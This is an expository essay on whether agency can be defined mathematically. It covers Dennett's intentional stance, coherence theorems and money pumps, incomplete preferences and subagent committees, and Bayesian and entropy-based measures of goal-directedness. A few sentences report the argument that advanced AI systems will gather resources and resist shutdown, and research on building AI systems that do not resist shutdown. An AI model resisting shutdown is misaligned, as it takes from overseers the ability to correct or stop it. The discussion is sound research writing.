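# Can agency be defined mathematically, and are humans agents?

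## What would a mathematical definition of agency have to do?

An agent, informally, is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. Researchers in biology, philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence apply the idea to things as different as bacteria, people and computer programs. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment, try to define agency mathematically. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. A successful definition would let people determine from a description of a system whether it is an agent, or to what degree, without first assuming that it has a mind.

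A definition of agency can be tested on four systems: a rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat, a chess program and a person. Almost everyone counts the person as an agent and excludes the rock, but people disagree about the thermostat and the chess program. The criterion "it pursues goals" doesn't separate these systems because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out, an observer can read a goal into anything that has outputs. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and the rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill.

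Requiring sensors and actions as well helps only a little. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig sorts agents into five kinds. The simplest kind follows fixed rules of the form "in this condition, do that", so an ordinary thermostat would count as an agent.

### A mouse at a fork

A mouse at a fork in a corridor illustrates the difficulty. Before each run, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to place cheese at the end of the left arm or the right. The mouse then smells cheese from one side, and 80 percent of the time that is the side with the cheese.

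The whiff is the mouse's observation, and turning left or right is its action. The environment is whatever lies outside the mouse and turns its actions into new observations, here the corridor, the coin, and the draught that carries the smell. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. A mouse that always responds to the same observation in the same way has four possible policies for a single run.

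A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome under the policy. If cheese has a utility of 1 and an empty arm has a utility of 0, following the smell has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

| Policy | Expected utility if cheese is worth 1 | A utility function for which this policy is best |
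|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | 0.8 | 1 for cheese, 0 for an empty arm |
| Avoid the smell | 0.2 | 0 for cheese, 1 for an empty arm |
| Always left | 0.5 | 1 for the left arm, 0 for the right |
| Always right | 0.5 | 1 for the right arm, 0 for the left |

An idealised agent has fixed beliefs and a fixed utility function, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. An ideal mouse that wants cheese, for example, follows the smell. But each of the other policies is also ideal for a mouse with different tastes, as the last column of the table shows. Every mouse therefore acts as if it maximised some utility function, and by the same reasoning so does the rock.

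Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a utility function from observed behaviour, has this problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues cite a result from 1998 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Researchers therefore add a principle for choosing among the candidate functions. One is Occam's razor, and another, now standard, is maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming that the behaviour is as random as the evidence allows.

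Description length gives Occam's razor a precise form. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. Suppose the mouse makes a thousand turns in no pattern. A utility function that rewards exactly that sequence has to list it, which takes about a thousand bits, so the supposed goal is as long as the behaviour it explains. "1 for cheese" is far shorter, but "1 for the left arm" and "downhill" are shorter still. A preference for simplicity therefore rules out contrived goals but still allows the rock to count as an agent.

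### Dennett's three stances

One could instead ask what an observer gains by treating a thing as an agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and knowledge of what the thing is made of. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what it is designed to do. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, but the method fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium.

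An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett noted that this works on people almost all the time, on most mammals, and even on clams. It also works on chess computers. An observer can predict that the computer will not take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would lose its rook.

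Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance also works on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answered that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and the beliefs and desires were chosen afterwards to fit. The rock is excluded for the same reason. The chess program still counts, because the stance narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and nobody in the room could work out its moves from physics.

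Dennett considered an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle. If agency is only a convenience for observers with limited minds, people are not agents to these Martians. Dennett replied that observers are free to choose whether to treat something as an agent, but whether doing so succeeds is an objective fact. Indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal vibrations would have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians who tracked only the particles would miss that pattern.

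I take this reply to work for the existence of the pattern, but it sets no threshold.

 

Dennett did not want a mathematical definition of agency. He held that there is "no magic moment" on the way from thermostat to person. If a thermostat could also detect shivering occupants, had some information about geography, and had to buy its own fuel, we could usefully ascribe gradually richer beliefs to it. The simple mechanism could regulate the water in a tank as well as the heat in a room, but as it gains these abilities, it suits fewer other jobs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for alignment researchers, concludes that they should stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one.

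*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical or mechanical account covers just those behaviours, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, since one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

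To make this mathematical, a definition still has to specify which beliefs a system "ought" to have, how to measure the gain in prediction, and which rival predictor to measure it against.

### Boundary, source and norm

Dennett started from the observer, whereas *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) names three conditions that a system must meet by itself to be an agent.

The individuality condition requires a system to separate itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

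Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected two simple readings of this. Spending energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Statistical influence does poorly as well: someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. They settled on modulation. Write S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment:

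dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These two equations are symmetrical because S and the environment affect each other. Both equations also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The relationship becomes asymmetrical when S temporarily changes some of those conditions, as the diver's muscles do at the cliff edge, in a way that the environment typically does not.

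Normativity requires the system to act according to its own goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate inside a well-defined individual, but they are not actions, because they do not follow from the person's goals or norms. A kitten warmed by its mother is not acting either. The warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the mother provides it. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient meets all three conditions.

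The three researchers think a single kind of organisation underlies the conditions. An agent is a network of processes that sustain one another and would each run down in isolation, and the network adjusts how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep it going. In their view, being alive is sufficient for this kind of organisation but not necessary, since self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also qualify.

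Of the four test cases, the definition counts only the person as an agent. It excludes the ordinary thermostat and the chess program because a designer chose their goals and nothing they do keeps them in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues accepted this, saying that a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. But Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny a robot vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent", although its maker chose its job. The exclusion is also awkward for alignment research, where a central worry is a machine that competently pursues a goal somebody else gave it.

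Abel, Barreto and colleagues adopt the three conditions but list adaptivity, the adjustment of outputs to inputs, as a separate fourth condition. They argue that all four depend on an observer's choices.

### What "clean" could mean

Barandiaran and colleagues also described the ideal. Hand someone a model whose variables carry no hint of what they stand for, and the definition should let them find the boundary, the norms and the agent almost automatically. Their own proposal, they admitted, falls short of this, since the modeller often chooses what counts as a background condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. The ideal breaks down into several demands:

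1. Something must fail to qualify. "Maximises some utility function" breaks this rule at once.
2. Clear cases must come out right, with the person in and the rock out. The thermostat is less clear. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some accounts based on capacities would admit a sufficiently complex thermostat, which most people would resist. A good definition might reasonably overrule them there.
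3. The boundary and the goal must come out of the definition, and nobody should have to put them in by hand. Definitions that lean on "action" or "perception" without explaining those words have the same defect.
4. Agency should be able to come in degrees. Chai and Railton go further and advise against seeking a canonical definition. They describe a profile of seven capacities, among them representation, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. If they are right, the answer is a list of numbers, and some pairs of systems have no ranking.
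5. Someone must be able to compute the measure. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, observe that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in real settings.

The philosopher Tugby reports a similar difficulty in defining goal-directedness by what a system would do if circumstances changed. He finds it hard to make such a definition non-circular and non-trivial while also avoiding counterexamples.

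The demands conflict with one another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded measure and algorithms for computing it, but the user has to supply a utility function, a class of utility functions, or a set of variables that the goal might concern. A definition based on description length can cover every goal that a program could express, but no algorithm can compute description length in general.

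Researchers also disagree about what evidence a definition may use. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* argues that behaviour alone is not enough. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

### Agency, capability and rationality

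Common definitions of an agent blend three separate questions: whether something is an agent, how capable it is, and whether it is rational. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) says that AI researchers have for decades defined an intelligent agent as one that acts effectively and purposefully, and a rational agent as one that acts for the best expected outcome. The first definition combines agency ("purposefully") with capability ("effectively").

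A mouse can have more of one of these properties and less of another. Suppose a cold dulls its nose, so that the smell points to the cheese only 55 percent of the time. Following the smell is still the best policy, so the mouse is as rational as before, but it is less capable because it now finds the cheese in only 55 percent of runs. A healthy mouse that gets distracted and turns away from the smell three times in ten is less rational but more capable, finding the cheese in 62 percent of runs (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Both mice are plainly after the cheese. If the idealised agent is the definition of agency, the distracted mouse is not an agent. Anyone who claims that humans are not agents needs to say which of these properties humans lack.

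### The missing model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from a reward signal, is a natural place to look for an existing definition. Its standard diagram shows an agent and an environment, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a canonical mathematical model only of the environment.

The Markov decision process is a mathematical model of the environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. A variant hides the state and reveals only an observation. The three researchers found no counterpart for the agent. They say it is a mistake to treat a popular algorithm such as Q-learning as that counterpart. Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of how much reward each action will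 lead to, is one way an agent could work, whereas a Markov decision process describes a whole family of problems.

Because of this gap, researchers struggle to define even familiar distinctions, such as the one between "model-based" and "model-free" agents, and the field's basic language makes it hard to ask where an agent ends and its environment begins. The gap was still open in October 2026, when *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposed a working definition whose parts include goals, memory and a generator of policies. The paper calls this a "conceptual decomposition" and leaves a rigorous formal model to later research.

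## Does consistent choice make something an agent?

Decision theorists have an older mathematical account of agents. They start from what a system would choose, check those choices for consistency, and derive the utility function from them. If this worked as a definition of agency, an observer could work out a system's goals from its choices instead of guessing them.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

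John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a 60 percent chance of cheese and a 40 percent chance of nothing. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the theorem's four conditions, or axioms, on a chooser's preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the chooser ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent.
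- **Transitivity:** a chooser who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence:** a chooser who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y. No outcome is infinitely good or bad.

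A chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u from outcomes to numbers represents them, in the sense that

X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X.

Suppose the mouse from the corridor prefers cheese to a cracker and a cracker to nothing. We set the utility of cheese to 1 and the utility of getting nothing to 0. The mouse then chooses between a certain cracker and a gamble that yields cheese with probability p and nothing otherwise. It takes the gamble when p is near 1 and the cracker when p is near 0, and the axioms imply that it is indifferent at some value of p in between. If that value is 0.6, the cracker has a utility of 0.6.

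The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function v = a·u + b, with a greater than 0, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. With a = 10 and b = 5, getting nothing is worth 5, the cracker 11 and cheese 15. Concluding that cheese is three times as good as getting nothing would be meaningless, but on every permitted scale the cracker lies 60 percent of the way from nothing to cheese.

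The theorem lets us describe preferences compactly. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, yet a hundred numbers are enough to determine every choice among them. But the numbers don't describe how the choices are made, since a mouse could satisfy the axioms even if nothing in its brain corresponded to a utility.

### Money pumps

The theorem gives nobody a reason to satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are meant to supply one.

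Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. They start with A and 10 in cash. A trader offers them C for A plus 1 in cash, and they accept. The trader then offers B for C and A for B at the same price. After three swaps they have A again, but only 7 in cash. No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher utility than itself.

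Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued from losses like this that optimisation strong enough to remove such obvious waste should produce systems in which people can't foresee any inconsistency. Thornley reconstructs the usual argument in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the chooser cares about and worse in none. The first premise is that a chooser that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow them. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these systems as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI often go on to infer that the systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

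### The triviality argument

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to that last inference. Even if every advanced system maximises expected utility, so does everything else.

His construction extends the point about the mouse's four policies to any deterministic policy. For each complete history h, define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

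Following the policy yields a utility of 1, the maximum, whatever the environment does, so the policy maximises expected utility. A slightly more careful choice of utility function makes it the only policy that does.

This works for a robot that only twitches. It also works for the person who paid 3 to get A back, if we assign 1 to histories in which they go round the circle and 0 to the rest. But we can't write down U without already knowing the policy, so we can't use it to predict anything new.

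The theorem still isn't trivial, because its axioms cover lotteries that nobody will ever offer. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), points out that the axioms constrain hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about observed behaviour over time. Connecting the two requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

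Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are world-states, or snapshots of a single moment, the trip looks like a mistake. If outcomes are world-trajectories, or complete courses of events, the traveller may simply like round trips, and no set of observed choices can be inconsistent.

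### What restores the content

The argument against the traveller can be made explicit. Suppose they start with $150, and write u(city, cash) for the utility of being in a city with that much money. If each move is an improvement, then

u(San Jose, 100) > u(San Francisco, 150)

u(Berkeley, 50) > u(San Jose, 100)

u(San Francisco, 0) > u(Berkeley, 50)

It follows that u(San Francisco, 0) > u(San Francisco, 150), so the traveller would rather be in San Francisco with no money than with 150. This is a contradiction only if we also assume that they value money. Restricting utility to states therefore lets us use the axioms to rule out some behaviour again, but only if we add two assumptions that aren't among them: a description of the state that leaves out the journey, and a guess about what the traveller wants.

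The restriction also excludes reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether they succeeded, since records can disappear or be false. Someone who wants to play a whole song will not be satisfied by playing only the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Ngo also thinks almost everyone is guided partly by moral rules about how to act, which are better described as preferences over trajectories than over states.

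Even the restriction to states fails if the states are detailed enough. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and has new memories, so strictly speaking they are not in the same state as before. Ngo concludes that we can find inconsistency only after grouping states by the features people consider important. But to do this, an observer has to decide which differences matter to the traveller, which is part of what the observer was trying to find out. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his broad argument. Whether or not those definitions are useful, any definition of consistent behaviour over time needs a rule for when two situations count as the same.

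Another way to avoid triviality is to apply Occam's razor and allow only utility functions with short descriptions. This excludes Shah's U for most policies, because U takes about as long to describe as the policy, and most policies have no short description. But the restriction assumes real goals have short descriptions in whatever language we use to measure length. It also still counts a robot that twitches once a second as an agent, just as it did the rock.

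The missing restriction might instead come from how systems are made. Developers who train an AI system by grading its results penalise behaviour that goes in circles, and natural selection works against animals that waste energy. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and argues that the coherence arguments do favour goal-directedness. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez says Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

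Such a force may well exist, but the case for it rests mainly on facts about training and evolution rather than on the theorem. If developers grade a system by its results, the grading already pushes the system to pursue results.

### Must a chooser be able to compare everything?

Critics of completeness ask whether everyone who violates an axiom really does face a loss.

Most people are indifferent between two pots of $10, so adding a dollar to one makes it the better choice. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

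The person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If we treated having no preference as a tie, the album would need the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, but the egg must have a higher utility with the dollar. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, says a person can lack a preference when they find several conflicting utility functions reasonable.

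These preferences can lead to a loss. Someone who owns A+ might swap it for B, since they don't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, since they don't prefer B to A either. They end up with A when they could have kept A+. If they decide each swap by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time. Thornley credits the example to the philosopher Ruth Chang and notes that, unlike in the three-way cycle, nothing forces the loss. The person could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

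He proposes preventing this with a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who gave up A+ for B must then refuse A, so they end up with either A+ or B.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes someone act against their preferences, assuming that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose they turned down X and now face a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The rule would force them to act against a preference only if they preferred Y to Z. But then Z would be worse than X too, and they would never have given up X to reach this choice.

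Thornley uses this result against the first premise of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to dominated strategies. Neither does Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from the chooser's preferences. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

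The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), gives a money pump for each of the four axioms and concludes that rationality requires all of them. Thornley replies that these arguments have disputable premises, so they aren't theorems. He also notes that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If the pump for completeness fails, the others don't apply to a chooser with incomplete preferences.

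A defender of the money-pump argument can object that Thornley's rule gives too much weight to the past. Two people with the same preferences and options could each own the album and be able to swap it for the egg. If only one of them gave up A+ earlier, the rule forbids that person from swapping but allows the other to. This is unreasonable if only the present state and its possible futures should matter.

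But the case against the round trip relied on this same assumption, and the axioms don't supply it here either. This objection is weak against a prediction about AI, since a program can easily keep a record of what it has refused. It has more force as a claim about what rationality requires, and Thornley's proof doesn't resolve it.

### Incomplete preferences as a committee

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed another way to describe a chooser with gaps in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He suggested treating it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accepts a swap only if no member loses by it. Two members are enough for the egg and the album:

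| Option | Member 1's utility | Member 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| B (album) | 3 | 1 |
| A+ (egg and a dollar) | 2 | 3 |
| A (egg) | 1 | 2 |

Both members prefer A+ to A. Member 1 vetoes any swap that gives up the album, and Member 2 vetoes any swap that gives up the egg. If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee can represent them.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Nobody can pump money out of an efficient market, but it has no single utility function, because its response to an offer depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. The committee's members in a market are real people or firms, but in general the committee is a way of writing preferences down and doesn't show that a chooser has separate parts.

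The committee never drifts from A+ to A, because Member 2 blocks the first swap. But suppose it holds A and could swap it for B, then B for A+. Member 2 vetoes the swap for B, so the committee keeps A even though both members prefer A+.

Wentworth changed his mind because of this kind of missed gain. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), credit Nate Soares with persuading him that the members would make a contract. Their example is a pizza that they have to share, with these utilities:

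| Topping | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni. Each could agree in advance to give up his veto with some probability, chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. The only overall change would be less mushroom and more pepperoni.

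Suppose that on 30 evenings in 100 they have mushroom and can switch only to anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and can switch only to pepperoni. John always gives up his veto, so they switch to anchovy on all 30 evenings. David gives up his half the time, so they switch to pepperoni on 30 of the 60. The number of anchovy evenings stays the same. David gains 2 on each evening they switch to anchovy and loses 1 on each evening they switch to pepperoni, an average gain of 0.3 over the 100 evenings. John loses 1 on each switch to anchovy and gains 2 on each switch to pepperoni, so his average gain is also 0.3.

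Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a chooser with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them, and that it will then maximise a single utility function. They present the argument as a sketch. It assumes, for example, that both members expect the same offers.

Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the problem. A chooser could instead reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utilities and better by at least one, then pick freely among the rest. This chooser would go from A through B to A+ without filling any gaps. If it couldn't foresee A+, it might miss it, which Thornley compares to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

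He also describes a case where no commitment helps. Someone has to choose A or B. Either they will miss a chance at A+ if they choose A, or they will miss a chance at B+ if they choose B, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If they choose A with probability p, their probability of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

Wentworth answered that a chooser can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. I think he is right that choosers are normally in this position, and that Thornley's rule doesn't cover it as stated, because the rule compares sequences known to be available. A chooser with probabilities for future offers could compare whole plans. But if its members share beliefs and can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats for every member maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The pizza contract maximises the sum that counts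 David's utility twice and John's once. Mushroom then scores 4, while anchovy and pepperoni both score 7, which is why David can toss a coin over his veto.

So the committee can end up behaving like a single maximiser, as Wentworth and Lorell claim. But the men's original preferences don't determine the two-to-one weighting. Other contracts, some with different weights, would also have left both men better off. A utility function inferred from the pizzas they ate would therefore reflect both their tastes and the contract they happened to agree on.

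Thornley concedes that a chooser with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to protect them, since filling a gap needn't lead it to choose an option over one it currently prefers. This matters to him because he hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

### Goals and consistency come apart

Consistency is informative once we have specified what counts as an outcome. If a mouse's preferences over cheese, crackers and nothing satisfy the axioms, we can use a few observed choices to predict how it will choose between new gambles. Its preferences also contain no cycle that a trader could exploit. Neither fact shows that the mouse is trying to bring anything about, because even a twitching robot's choices can be perfectly consistent if the outcomes are whole histories.

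Something can also have goals without choosing consistently. A person who can't rank the egg against the album still wants both, and would go to some trouble to save either from a fire. Someone who pays to swap one flat for a second, then a third, then the first again is wasting money, but they are still looking for somewhere to live. If agency meant satisfying the axioms, neither person would be an agent, but the robot would be one when described over histories.

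## Can an agent be recognised from its behaviour?

Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it as an agent tells an observer nothing new about what it will do. Several researchers have turned this idea into a calculation. They write one model that predicts a system's behaviour from a goal and another that predicts it without one, then compare how well each matches what the system did. The calculation doesn't require perfectly consistent choices, so a system can make mistakes and still count as an agent.

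### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) considers a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. An observer can describe the system as a device or as an agent. A device is a rule that goes straight from past inputs and outputs to the next output, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". To describe the system as an agent, the observer names a goal and works out which actions would serve that goal in the system's environment.

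The same system can be described as a device that reacts to its inputs or as an agent that pursues a goal, and the simpler description is usually preferred. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "turn on the heating when the room is too cold", is about as short as the agent description, "keep the room near 20 degrees". A program that plays the board game Go may consist of a network that only reacts to the position on the board, but describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is short.

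The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each device assigns some probability to the outputs y, given the inputs x. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture: M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x).
2. Do the same for agents, with one entry for each goal u. Since real agents make mistakes, assume that an agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all values of ε and then over the goals: M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).
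3. Before looking at the behaviour, treat "device" and "agent" as equally likely.
4. Apply Bayes' rule: P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this experiment, an agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon. A device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which gives 24 possible situations. The first time a situation comes up, the device mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move whenever the situation recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and so on.

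The table shows the negative log-likelihood of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The unit is the nat, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
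| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the agent mixture does better by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, a probability of 0.999.

The same arithmetic gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 for the triangle that took 66 steps. It pursued its balloon less efficiently than the triangle that went straight there, but its longer path provided more evidence. The probability therefore measures how confident an observer should be that the triangle is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

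Another limit is that the calculation compares only two mixtures. For the random path, Bayes' rule gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, but this means only that the device mixture did less badly than the other. Guessing that all four moves are equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either mixture's score.

### Changing one's mind

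In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. Treating the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicts this path badly, because whichever balloon the observer chooses as the goal, a long stretch of the path leads away from it and has to count as mistakes. The fixed-goal agents scored 92.14, worse than the devices' 64.49, so the observer would have classed the triangle as a device because it switched balloons.

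Orseau and colleagues therefore gave the agent mixture a prior over sequences of goals, in which the probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1). With this prior the agents scored 30.30 and won easily. For an agent that never switches, the new prior adds a penalty of at most ln(t + 1), or about 4.6 nats after 100 steps. Each switch adds more, because without a penalty for switching, an observer could explain any path as a series of momentary wants.

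### What the odds depend on

The researchers chose what a device could sense. If they had let it sense the direction of each balloon, a simple reactive rule might have predicted the straight path as well as the goal did.

One way to avoid this choice is to include every device that a computer could simulate and weight each by 2^(−length), where length is its description length in bits. But some of these devices contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however long the observer watches, so the evidence for agency has an upper limit.

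Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning, so this change creates the opposite risk that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they propose setting the penalty for agents at twice the description length of their goals. They offer the factor of two only as an example, and it doesn't follow from the theory. They call the resulting probability subjective, and say that it could also reflect the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

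### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure a degree of goal-directedness instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads towards it with probability 0.8. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

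P(action d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′]),

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures how reliably the mouse favours better actions. It is 0 for random behaviour and infinite for a mouse that never errs. Here the mouse is four times as likely to approach the cheese as to leave it, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's actions under the best-fitting policy, minus their average log-probability under random behaviour:

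(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties. First, replacing the utility function U with a·U + b leaves the score unchanged for any a other than 0. If the observer doubles every utility, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. Second, the score is 0 for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when the system follows a uniquely best policy. For one decision the maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, and for several decisions it is the sum of these logarithms. Third, a system scores 0 for any utility function whose value its actions cannot affect.

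Since β can be negative, a policy that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time has β = −ln 2 and also scores 0.19. Avoiding the cheese that often is no more likely to happen by chance than finding it that often. To distinguish the two, one can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. MacDermott and colleagues mention this option but don't adopt it.

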